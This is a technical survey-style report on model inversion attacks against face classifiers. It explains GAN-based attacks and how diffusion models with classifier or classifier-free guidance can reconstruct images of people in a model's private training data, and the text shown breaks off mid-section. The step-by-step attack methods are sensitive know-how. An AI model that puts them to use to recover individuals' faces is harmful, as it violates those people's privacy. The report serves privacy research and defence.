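# Diffusion models and classifier-free guidance in model inversion attacks

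## Model inversion and the role of an image prior

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct what the model's private training data looked like. Most research on these attacks uses face classifiers, which are neural networks that take a photograph and return, for each person in the training set, the probability that the photograph shows that person. The attacker, who has the network but none of the training photographs, picks one person from the list of labels and tries to produce an image with that person's features. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) compares the attacker to a sketch artist who draws faces from what the model has learned.

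Researchers call the network under attack the target model, the chosen class the target label, and the training photographs the private data. The attacker usually also has public data, meaning images of the same kind that show other people. Face photographs are easy to collect from the internet, and experimenters choose public sets that share no labels with the private set. The attacker can therefore learn what faces look like in general from public data, but must get anything specific to the target person from the target model.

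In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) trace the attack to a 2014 study of genetic privacy, in which researchers recovered patients' genetic markers from a linear regression that predicted drug doses. In 2015 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues extended the attack to faces and small neural networks, but the recovered images were blurry and hardly recognisable.

Attacks differ in how much of the target model the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, as can anyone who downloads a published model. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the output scores. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees only the predicted label. The attacks in this section are white-box unless the text says otherwise.

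Model inversion differs from two other privacy attacks with similar names or aims. In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it, whereas in model inversion the attacker starts from a label instead of a record. Gradient inversion targets federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send in only their gradients. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker intercepts a gradient and searches for the input and label that would have produced it. This recovers the particular examples behind one training update, whereas model inversion, as this report uses the term, recovers the typical look of a class from a finished model.

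### Why the classifier alone is not enough

Let x stand for an image and y for the target label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, state the attacker's goal as sampling from p(x | y), the distribution of private images that carry the label y. Bayes' rule splits this distribution into two factors:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The target model supplies an estimate of p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image. The other factor, p(x), is the image prior, which is the probability of x as an image of the relevant kind, regardless of whose face it shows. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an attacker looking for the single most probable image maximizes log p(y | x) + log p(x) over x. Under this formulation, the attack can succeed by producing a new image that is typical of the person, without recovering an actual training photograph.

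Early attacks maximised only the first term, starting from some image and changing its pixels along the gradient of the target model's score for y. Zhang and colleagues reran the 2015 algorithm of this kind against three deep face classifiers. It produced meaningless patterns that the target model assigned to the intended person, but a separate classifier trained to recognise the same people identified almost none of them. Zheng (2023), in *Targeted Image Reconstruction by Sampling Pre-trained Diffusion Model*, shows an image that looks like noise but that the target model classifies with 99% confidence. The effect also occurs outside face recognition. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that humans could not recognise but that classifiers of everyday objects and handwritten digits labelled with 99.99% confidence.

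Model inversion without an image prior can produce noise that the classifier scores highly, because the classifier is trained only on faces, to tell apart the people in its data. Training does not constrain its output for other inputs, so high scores occur throughout the space of possible pixel values, most of which is static. Even for real faces, as Struppek and colleagues point out, the classifier can identify a person from some combination of features that no other class shares, and it may never learn the rest of what the person looks like. Zheng compares this to recognising a close friend at once but being unable to draw the friend's portrait. In terms of Bayes' rule, the noise images have a high p(y | x) but a p(x) close to zero, so an attack that leaves out p(x) cannot reject them.

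An image prior without the classifier also fails. Zhang and colleagues tested a baseline that generated faces from public data without using the target model. The faces looked realistic but scored 0% on matching the target identity.

The same paper proves a theorem relating the predictive power of p(y | x) to how much the model leaks. Predictive power is how much the model's log-likelihood for the right label improves when it sees the sensitive features, such as the central part of a face. If one model has more predictive power than another for every label, the distribution that an ideal attacker infers from it is at least as close to the true private distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another). The proof assumes that the attacker already has a good estimate of the prior. In the experiments, attack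 success generally rose with predictive power.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

The target model gives high scores to noise, so its scores cannot show whether an attack succeeded. Researchers instead train an evaluation classifier, a second network with a different architecture, on the same private data. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this classifier assigns to the target label. It is used in place of human judgment, and later work questions how reliable it is.

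The remaining common measures are distances, so a lower value means a closer match. KNN distance is the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest private image of the target label, in the feature space of the evaluation classifier's second-to-last layer. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures the distance between two sets of images using the mean and covariance of each set's features. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images using the internal activations of a pretrained network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.

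Scores are safest to compare within a single experiment because papers use different protocols. Zhang and colleagues started each search five times, kept the result with the lowest loss on the target model, and reported 28% accuracy against the VGG16 network. When Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, they averaged over all five restarts and reported 21%. They also computed FID only over reconstructions that the evaluation classifier had already accepted.

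### Attacks that search inside a GAN

The obstacle to using Bayes' rule directly is that nobody can write down p(x) for faces. The usual solution since 2019 has been a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks in competition. A generator G turns a random vector z, the latent vector, into an image, and a discriminator D tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training on public faces, G turns almost any z from the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I) into a plausible face. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) gives the common template as a sum of two losses:

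minimise over z: L_id(z) + λ · L_prior(z)

L_id falls as the target model's confidence in the target label for G(z) rises, L_prior penalises implausible images, and λ sets the balance between the two. The reconstruction is the image that G produces from the z with the lowest total loss.

Generative Model Inversion (GMI), the attack of Zhang and colleagues, introduced this scheme. It uses unlabelled public images and the target model's gradients. The prior loss is the discriminator's negated output, −D(G(z)), and the identity loss is the negative log of the target model's score, −log p(y | G(z)). While the GAN trains, an additional term rewards the generator when different latent vectors lead to different features inside the target model. If every generated face produced the same features, the search could not distinguish between them. GMI was tested on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs,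 against target models trained on about 30,000 images of 1,000 people. It reached an attack accuracy of 28% to 46% depending on the architecture, while the pixel search stayed near zero.

**KED-MI.** Chen and colleagues observed that GMI's generator learns faces in general and makes little use of the target model until the search begins. Their attack, KED-MI, first runs every public image through the target model and records its soft label, the model's probabilities for the K private classes. The discriminator then sorts images into K + 1 classes, K for the private labels and one for fakes, which pushes the generator to keep the features that the target model responds to. A further loss term favours generated images that the target model classifies confidently, as it would its own training data.

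KED-MI also searches for a distribution of latent vectors instead of a single point, because a classifier maps many photographs to one person. It optimises the mean and variance of a Gaussian over z, and each draw from that Gaussian gives another picture of the person. In the paper's comparison, attack accuracy against VGG16 rose from 21% with GMI to 72% with KED-MI. Accuracy was 43% with only the customised GAN and 47% with only the search over a distribution.

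An experiment on handwritten digits shows the benefit of KED-MI's customised GAN. Chen and colleagues trained the target model on the digits 0 to 4 and gave the attacker only images of 5 to 9. GMI's reconstructions of 0 tended to look like 6. The target model still classified them as 0 because it had not been trained on 6, but an evaluation classifier trained on all ten digits did not. KED-MI produced zeros from the same public images.

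**PLG-MI.** In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that KED-MI still mixes the features of all classes in one latent space. Before training a GAN, their attack ranks all public images for each private label by the target model's confidence in that label and keeps the top n (30 in the experiments). These images receive the label as a pseudo-label, though they show other people who resemble the private person to the target model. If the private person is a young man with blond hair, the selected images mostly show people with the same colouring. PLG-MI then trains a conditional GAN whose generator takes a label along with z, so that the later search stays within the part of the latent space that belongs to one person.

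Yuan and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), which earlier attacks had minimised. The gradient of that loss with respect to the target class's raw score, or logit, is p(y | x) − 1, which approaches zero as the target model becomes certain. The search then stalls, often long before the face resembles a particular person. Their max-margin loss instead subtracts the target label's logit from the largest logit among all other labels. Its gradient with respect to the logits stays constant however confident the model becomes.

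These changes raised attack accuracy to between 97% and 100% on CelebA. The attack is harder when the public and private images come from different datasets. With public faces from FaceScrub, a collection of web photographs, and VGG16 as the target model, KED-MI's accuracy fell to 5%, while PLG-MI still reached 55%. Much of the private information in these results must have come through the choice of pseudo-labels and the target model's guidance during GAN training. This method carries over almost unchanged to diffusion models.

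Plug & Play Attacks (PPA), by Struppek and colleagues, decouple the GAN from the target model. They take an off-the-shelf StyleGAN2, a high-resolution image GAN pretrained on public photographs, and reuse it against any target model in the same domain. StyleGAN2 first maps z to an intermediate vector w, in which separate features of a face are less entangled, and PPA optimises w using the Poincaré distance as its loss. This distance, from hyperbolic geometry, grows steeply near the edge of the space and so keeps a useful gradient at high confidence.

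Instead of using a discriminator term, PPA applies random crops to the image during the search and again at the end, when it keeps only the results whose scores stay high under the transformations. This final filter is meant to remove images that score highly without resembling the target person. For example, the target model gave scores close to 1.0 to three generated faces that look nothing like the target person or each other, but their average scores dropped to nearly zero under random transformations.

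PPA reached 88% attack accuracy against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, using a GAN trained on a different face collection. GMI reached 13% and KED-MI 6%, whereas KED-MI had outperformed GMI on CelebA. Struppek and colleagues suspect that a GAN customised to one target model learns to produce fooling images when public and private photographs differ in style.

### Why optimised latent vectors drift

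A GAN gives the attacker only part of the prior that Bayes' rule calls for. It restricts the search to images the generator can produce, but how plausible those images are also depends on z. During training, the generator received only vectors drawn from N(0, I), so the discriminator corrected few or none of the images that come from vectors improbable under that Gaussian. The identity loss does not penalize such vectors. It moves z wherever the target model's score increases, including out of the region where the generator is reliable.

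Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, plotted PLG-MI's latent vectors for four target labels during the search. The vectors began as scattered Gaussian draws and gathered into tight clusters away from N(0, I), while the corresponding faces visibly deteriorated. This is what one would expect, since PLG-MI's final search minimises only the max-margin loss, which has no term for the prior. The images get worse relative to the start of the same search, not relative to earlier attacks. On the same type of target model, Yuan and colleagues report an FID of 26.75 for PLG-MI against 27.92 for its predecessor KED-MI. The plot covers only four labels, one attack and one target model, and the researchers who made it were proposing a replacement for PLG-MI.

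Wang and colleagues had already put the missing term into a formula. They search for a distribution q(z) of latent vectors that minimises

E[−log p(y | G(z))] + γ · KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I))

where E is the average over vectors drawn from q, and the KL term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q moves away from the Gaussian. With γ = 1 the solution is the Bayes posterior over z. As γ grows without limit, the classifier stops mattering and the attack returns random public-style faces. At γ = 0 the prior over z vanishes and q shrinks to the single vector that the target model scores highest. PLG-MI's search corresponds to γ = 0.

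However, keeping reconstructions close to the prior can reduce accuracy, because the prior is learned from images of other people. Struppek and colleagues left out the discriminator, arguing that it would hold reconstructions close to the public images and away from the private ones. When they put it back, accuracy fell from 94% to 79% and FID improved only from 46.3 to 45.6. Peng, Han and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, measured the effect of the mismatch by mixing private images into the prior in varying proportions. Attack performance fell steadily as the gap between the prior and the private data widened. To reduce this gap, they run an attack, fine-tune the generator on the most convincing reconstructions, and attack again. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, widen the search by optimising the features between the generator's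 blocks as well as its input, within a fixed distance that keeps the images realistic.

### Diffusion models as the prior

Li and colleagues blame the low fidelity of GAN-based attacks on two things: drift, and the GANs themselves, which are hard to train and prone to collapse. A diffusion model avoids the contest between two networks. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a fixed procedure that adds a little Gaussian noise to an image at each of T steps, with T = 1,000, until almost nothing of the image remains. There is no need to run the steps one by one, because the noisy image at step t has a closed form:

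xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I)

Here x₀ is the clean image and ε is the noise. The number ᾱₜ, the share of the image's variance that survives at step t, falls from almost 1 to almost 0. To train the model, one takes a public face, picks a random step t, adds noise according to the formula, and asks a neural network to estimate that noise. This network is the noise predictor, ε_θ, and its loss is the squared error:

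L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, since the formula for xₜ can be solved for x₀. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats noise prediction and clean-image prediction as mathematically equivalent.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise x_T and repeats one update from t = T down to t = 1:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · n

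In each step, the sampler subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise and rescales the result. In every step except the last, it then adds a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise n. Here αₜ is the ratio of ᾱₜ to ᾱₜ₋₁, and σₜ sets the size of the fresh noise.

Ho and colleagues note that this procedure resembles Langevin dynamics, with ε_θ acting as a learned gradient of the data density. This is useful for model inversion because the noise estimate, with its sign reversed and suitably scaled, approximates the gradient of log p(x) at every noise level, which points towards images that are more probable under the prior. A GAN does not provide this gradient. The attacker can add information about the target label to the gradient at each sampling step, which is the idea behind guidance.

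The main drawback is speed. By the estimate of Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generating 50,000 tiny images took about 20 hours with such a model and less than a minute with a GAN on the same graphics card. An attack that optimises the starting noise suffers more, as it has to carry gradients back through every denoising step. Song and colleagues offer a faster sampler, DDIM, that uses the same trained network. At each step it computes the estimated clean image x̂₀ and then noises it again to the next, lower level, reusing the estimated noise instead of drawing new noise:

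xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

The sampler can skip most of the steps, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. It is also deterministic, so a given starting noise x_T always produces the same image. An attacker can therefore search over x_T as they would over the latent vector z of a GAN. This search again risks drift, because the noise predictor is also trained for starting points that look like Gaussian draws.

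"Inversion" also has another meaning. DDIM's deterministic path from noise to image is nearly reversible, as *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) explains, so one can run it backwards from a photograph to find the noise that regenerates the photograph. Papers on image editing call this DDIM inversion, or simply inversion. It requires the photograph, which an attacker in model inversion does not have.

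Each diffusion step takes a lot of computation on large images, so many current systems use latent diffusion, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced. A pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, reduces each image to a small code, and the diffusion model adds noise to these codes and removes it. An attack that uses such a model can optimise the code and leave the fine detail to the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that restores the image. Here "latent" means a compressed image, whereas a GAN's latent vector is a random input that the generator turns into an image.

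## How guidance steers a diffusion model toward a label

A diffusion model trained on public faces generates a different face from each sample of starting noise, without favoring any private label. Guidance steers the model toward a label by changing only the noise estimate at each denoising step. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) uses a classifier to compute this change, while *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) uses the diffusion model itself. Both methods were developed for ordinary image generation, where the developer has labelled training images. An attacker has no images of the target label, so neither method works without some adaptation.

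### Classifier guidance

The gradient of log p(xₜ), which the noise predictor approximates, is called the score. With the scaling written out, the approximation is:

∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

To draw images that carry the label y, the sampler needs the score of p(xₜ | y) instead. By Bayes' rule,

log p(xₜ | y) = log p(xₜ) + log p(y | xₜ) − log p(y)

The term log p(y) does not depend on xₜ, so its gradient is zero:

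∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Model inversion starts from the same split between image prior and classifier, but here it applies at every noise level and not only to finished images. The diffusion model supplies ∇ log p(xₜ), and a classifier supplies ∇ log p(y | xₜ). Multiplying by −√(1 − ᾱₜ) turns the sum back into a noise estimate:

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

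Bayes' rule corresponds to s = 1. The sampler uses ε̂ in place of ε_θ, so each step removes noise and moves the image in the direction that raises the classifier's probability for y. This form suits the deterministic DDIM sampler. For the sampler that adds fresh noise, Dhariwal and Nichol shift the mean of each step by s times the step's variance times the classifier's gradient. They assume that the classifier's log-probability is close to linear over the width of one step, which is reasonable when the steps are small.

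In practice, s = 1 was too weak. Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unconditional model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals. At s = 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. At s = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, the images did look like the class, and FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0.

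Since s · ∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)ˢ, guidance steers the sampler toward a density proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)ˢ. A larger s more strongly favours images to which the classifier assigns a high probability of y. The scale s resembles a temperature for the classifier, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the match would be exact only if one rescaled the powered probabilities to sum to one over all labels, which guidance does not do.

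Stronger guidance makes the images less varied. Dhariwal and Nichol measured this on a model that already took class labels as input. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.69 without guidance to 0.88 at s = 10. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, dropped from 0.63 to 0.32. FID, which depends on both, was best at s = 1, where it was 4.59, compared with 10.94 without guidance and 9.11 at s = 10.

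### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans had two objections to using a classifier. First, it has to be trained on noisy images, so a developer cannot use an existing one. Second, a sampler that follows a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image until a classifier gives the wrong answer. Guided images might therefore score well on classifier-based measures partly because they fool classifiers. The second objection is stronger in model inversion, where the attacker guides with the same model that assigns high scores to static.

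Their alternative uses Bayes' rule in the other direction. If p(y | xₜ) is proportional to p(xₜ | y) / p(xₜ), then the classifier's gradient is the difference between two scores, and a diffusion model can estimate both:

∇ log p(y | xₜ) ≈ −[ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε_θ(xₜ, t)] / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

Here ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) is the noise estimate when the network receives the label, and ε_θ(xₜ, t) is the estimate without it. Ho and Salimans start from a model that is already conditional and apply classifier guidance to it with weight w:

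ε̃ = ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − w · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Substituting the difference of scores for the gradient gives the formula for classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − w · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

When the guidance weight w is 0, the sampler uses only the conditional estimate. When w > 0, it moves past the conditional estimate, in the direction away from the unconditional one. This raises the image's probability given the label and lowers its unconditional probability, which exaggerates the features that distinguish the class.

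One network can produce both estimates. During training, Ho and Salimans randomly replace the label with an empty one and keep the usual loss, so the network learns to predict noise with and without a label. During sampling, the network has to run twice per step, which makes each step slower than guidance with a small classifier.

On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with the label dropped 10% of the time, FID improved from 1.8 at w = 0 to 1.55 at w = 0.1 and then worsened to 26.22 at w = 4. Over the same range, the Inception Score rose from 54 to 260. This score is high when a pretrained classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the set covers many classes. The trade-off between the two measures was about as good when the label was dropped 20% of the time, and worse at 50%.

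The ratio p(x | y) / p(x) acts as an implied classifier only in an idealised sense. Ho and Salimans point out that training does not force the difference between the two noise estimates to be the gradient of any function, so in general no actual classifier corresponds to it. They take this as evidence that guidance can improve classifier-based scores without attacking a classifier.

**Two scales.** Many papers and programs write the same rule differently, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) does:

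ε̃ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) + s · [ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε_θ(xₜ, t)]

Expanding the brackets shows that s = 1 + w, so s = 1 is plain conditional sampling and s = 0 ignores the label. A guidance strength of 3 can therefore mean w = 3 in one paper and w = 2 in another. Some theoretical work writes γ or ω for s. The classifier guidance scale corresponds to 1 + w when the model is unconditional and to w when the model already takes labels.

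### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that x is a single number, such as one measurement of a face. Across the public it follows N(0, 1), and across photographs of the target person it follows N(1, 0.5), where 0.5 is the variance. The density that guidance appears to aim at is p(x | y)¹⁺ʷ · p(x)⁻ʷ, rescaled to integrate to one. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

−(1 + w)(x − 1)² + w · x²/2

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with

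mean 2(1 + w)/(2 + w) and variance 1/(2 + w)

At w = 0 the mean is 1, which is correct for this person. As w grows, the mean rises toward 2, reaching 1.33 at w = 1 and 1.67 at w = 4, and the variance shrinks toward zero.

The limit is 2 because the implied classifier p(x | y) / p(x) is proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²/2), which is largest at x = 2. A measurement of 2 is better evidence for this person than a measurement of 1 because so few members of the public have it, and the classifier's value is about 1.6 times as high there. But a measurement of 2 is not typical of the person, since only about 8% of their own photographs lie at 2 or beyond.

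So strong guidance produces something like a caricature that exaggerates the features that set the person apart. In the example, any accurate evaluation classifier is more confident at 2 than at 1. An attacker who raises w can therefore increase attack accuracy while moving the images away from the person's usual appearance. FID would get worse, because both the shift and the loss of variety increase it.

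### What guided samplers draw from

The sharpened density in the example only approximates what a real sampler produces. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that neither the stochastic sampler, DDPM, nor the deterministic one, DDIM, draws from that density. To do so, a sampler would need the score of the sharpened density after noise has blurred it. Guidance instead blurs the conditional and unconditional densities separately and then sharpens, which gives a different result.

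Bradley and Nakkiran solve a Gaussian case exactly. After rescaling, its variances match those in the example above, and the same equations give the means when the person's photographs are centred on 1. Each entry in the table is a mean followed by a variance.

| w | s | Sharpened density | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33, 0.33 | 1.50, 0.29 | 1.62, 0.25 |
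| 4 | 5 | 1.67, 0.17 | 1.94, 0.11 | 2.33, 0.03 |

Both samplers overshoot the sharpened density, DDIM by more. At w = 4, DDIM lands beyond 2, the point where the implied classifier is most confident. This happens because that point lies at 2/√ᾱₜ for a noisy image, which is much further out at high noise levels. Guidance pulls the sample toward that distant point in the early steps, and the later steps only partly undo this.

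Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, construct a case in which sharpening should have no effect. Two classes occupy regions that don't overlap, so the true classifier gives probability 1 inside the correct region, and raising 1 to any power changes nothing. Guided samples nevertheless cluster at the edge of the region furthest from the other class. The researchers call these extreme examples archetypes. They also prove that if the estimated scores contain any error, a large enough guidance weight w can send almost all samples outside the range of real data. The sampling path first moves into regions where training examples are rare and the estimates are poor, and it may not return. This may explain the distorted images that strong guidance produces, and it is a particular worry in an attack, where the conditional estimate is often crude.

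An exact expression exists for deterministic guided sampling. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, show that the output density is the sharpened density multiplied by a correction factor:

exp(−½ · w(1 + w) · ∫ g²(t) · ‖∇ log p(xₜ | y) − ∇ log p(xₜ)‖² dt)

The integral runs along the path that leads to the image, and g(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The factor reduces the probability of images whose paths cross regions where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree strongly. *REPA-G* (2026) notes that classifier guidance does not exactly target its sharpened density either.

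These analyses mostly treat a class as a single cluster, but a person's photographs form several, for example with and without glasses. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models the class as a mixture of Gaussians and the unconditional network as one broad Gaussian, because unconditional models tend to be cruder. In this model, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall mean by s. It also makes images more likely if they are close to the one the sampler would reach from a starting noise of exactly zero, but this concentration is limited, however large s becomes.

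They tested this on the image generator FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts whose unguided images split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance grew stronger, more of the images showed the version predicted by the zero-noise start, though some still showed the other. If the same holds for faces, strongly guided reconstructions will look more alike than the person's photographs do.

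Guided images usually look better even though guidance distorts the distribution in all these ways. Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible causes. Guidance may distort even a perfect model's output in a way that people like, or it may keep samples in regions where an imperfect model is most accurate. They think both probably occur. In a model inversion attack, the first effect moves reconstructions away from the private photographs, while the second can move them closer. The ImageNet results fit a mixture of the two, since FID improves slightly at low w and worsens greatly at high w.

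Studies agree more about how guidance affects classifier scores. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* reviews a proof that, for roughly orthogonal Gaussian classes, guidance raises classification confidence and lowers the entropy of the output, a measure of its spread. In simulations with 10,000 runs for each guidance strength, *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) finds that guidance lowers the average of one divided by the classifier's probability, though it does not improve every sample. The samples with the lowest probabilities dominate that average, so much of the gain comes from having fewer images that miss the class badly.

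### Noisy images and the target model

In an attack with classifier guidance, the target model serves as the classifier. The attacker needs the target model's gradient, so the method is white-box unless the attacker estimates gradients from many queries. The diffusion model can be unconditional and trained on public faces, because the target model supplies all the information about the private labels.

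Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images, whereas the owner of a target model normally trains it on clean photographs. Early in sampling, xₜ is almost pure noise, so the target model's gradient has little to do with faces. The attacker cannot retrain the target model on noisy private photographs because the attacker does not have them. The attacker could train a noise-tolerant substitute, but *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which studies ways of fooling classifiers, warns that this requires extra training and that the substitute's predictions may differ from the target's.

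In principle the clean-image classifier already determines the correct probability for a noisy image. It is an average over all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, as Liu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *A Posterior-Dynamics Framework for Imaging Inverse Problems with Pretrained Diffusion Priors*, set out for image restoration:

p(y | xₜ) = ∫ p(y | x₀) · p(x₀ | xₜ) dx₀

Computing this average at every step would require drawing many clean images for each noisy one. The usual remedy is to replace them with a single estimate, which the noise predictor provides in one evaluation:

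x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

The attacker feeds x̂₀ to the target model, computes the loss for the target label, and carries the gradient back through the noise predictor to xₜ. At every step, the target model therefore receives an input closer to a photograph than xₜ. Carrying the gradient back requires an extra backward pass through a large network.

The estimate x̂₀ is poor at the start of sampling. The noise predictor is trained to minimise squared error, so x̂₀ approximates the mean of all the clean images compatible with xₜ. When xₜ is nearly pure noise, this mean is close to the average of all public faces, which is a blur. The target model did not train on such blurs. Even a classifier that handled them well would give a misleading gradient, because its score for an average face differs from the average of its scores for individual faces.

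In the Gaussian example, x̂₀ = √ᾱₜ · xₜ, and the clean values compatible with xₜ are spread around x̂₀ with variance 1 − ᾱₜ. Averaging the classifier over that spread gives a pull of (2 − x̂₀)/(2 − ᾱₜ) toward 2, while evaluating it only at x̂₀ gives a pull of 2 − x̂₀. The shortcut therefore exaggerates the pull by a factor of 2 − ᾱₜ, which is almost 2 at the beginning and falls to 1 at the end. Liu, Pang and colleagues describe a similar overconfidence for a cruder shortcut that evaluates the clean-image likelihood at the rescaled noisy image. The error is largest in the noisy early steps, which settle the overall structure of an image, while later steps mostly add detail. By the time the target model's gradient becomes reliable, there may be little of the face left to change.

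A diffusion prior does not guarantee that a guided image shows the class. *TRAIL* (2025) computes the same kind of clean estimate and guides denoising with a classifier's signals, but it does so to make adversarial images that the classifier gets wrong. The guidance is much the same as in model inversion, although *TRAIL* starts from a partly noised real picture and adapts the diffusion model along the way. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples, but their classifier was trained on noisy images, unlike the target model in an attack.

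### A label that the public model does not know

Classifier-free guidance avoids running the target model on noisy inputs because it uses no classifier while sampling. Instead, it needs a conditional noise estimate ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) for the target label. A diffusion model trained on public faces gives the attacker the unconditional estimate but not the conditional one, because the private person is not among its labels. There are three main ways to obtain the conditional estimate.

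The attacker can label public images with the target model and train the diffusion model on these pseudo-labeled images. *Unstoppable Attack* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the predicted label of each public image as its condition, then samples with the target label and a chosen guidance strength. This needs no gradients or scores, so it works in the label-only setting. Diff-MI, a white-box attack by Li and colleagues, instead follows the GAN-based attack PLG-MI and keeps the public images that score highest for each private label.

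In both cases the condition y now means "public faces that the target model associates with this person" rather than "photographs of this person". Guidance then exaggerates the features that distinguish these lookalikes from the general public. Suppose that in the Gaussian example the lookalikes centre on 0.5, with the same variance of 0.5, while the real person still centres on 1. The sharpened density now has mean (1 + w)/(2 + w), which is 0.5 at w = 0 and approaches 1 as w grows. Here stronger guidance moves reconstructions toward the person on average instead of overshooting, although their variance still shrinks.

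The numbers were chosen for convenience, and the attacker does not know how far the lookalikes fall short of the person. The target model may also have picked them for a feature unrelated to the face, such as the background, and guidance would exaggerate that too. Measurements from actual attacks are therefore a better guide to the best w than theory.

A face recognition model represents any face as a vector, called an embedding, even if the person was not in its training data. A diffusion model can learn from public faces to generate a face from its embedding, and then accept a private person's embedding as the condition. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) lists two such generators, ID3PM and Arc2Face, and *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) trains one on embeddings recovered from protected face data.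 The attacker needs the person's embedding or a good substitute, which a class label alone does not provide.

With white-box access, the attacker can use the target model's gradient to steer generation toward the label, either at each sampling step through x̂₀, the current estimate of the clean image, or by changing the diffusion model itself. Li and colleagues change the diffusion model after their pseudo-label training. They run the sampler to the end, give the finished image to the target model, and use the resulting loss to adjust a small part of the noise predictor. The target model then receives complete images instead of noisy ones or early estimates, but the gradient must be backpropagated through the sampling process.

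Li and colleagues argue that pseudo-labels alone may carry too little information when public and private images differ a lot, because the target model judges unfamiliar faces less accurately. Gradients add information, but they also bring back the risk that Ho and Salimans wanted to avoid, since the attacker is again optimising images against a classifier. Li and colleagues found that adjusting every layer this way destroyed the diffusion model's ability to predict noise and led to meaningless images, so they changed only a few layers.

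## Using an unmodified pretrained diffusion model

Plug & Play Attacks (PPA) reuse one off-the-shelf StyleGAN2 against many face classifiers. An attacker could likewise download a diffusion model trained on public faces and steer its output without changing its weights. Researchers call such attacks training-free. They have worked well when the attacker has a detailed numerical record of a private image, such as a face embedding. When the attacker has only a class label, the published evidence is one successful attack on one person.

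### Two ways to steer a fixed model

With the deterministic DDIM sampler, the whole denoising chain is a single function G of the starting noise x_T. If Sₜ stands for the step that takes xₜ to xₜ₋₁, then

x₀ = G(x_T) = S₁(S₂(⋯ S_T(x_T) ⋯))

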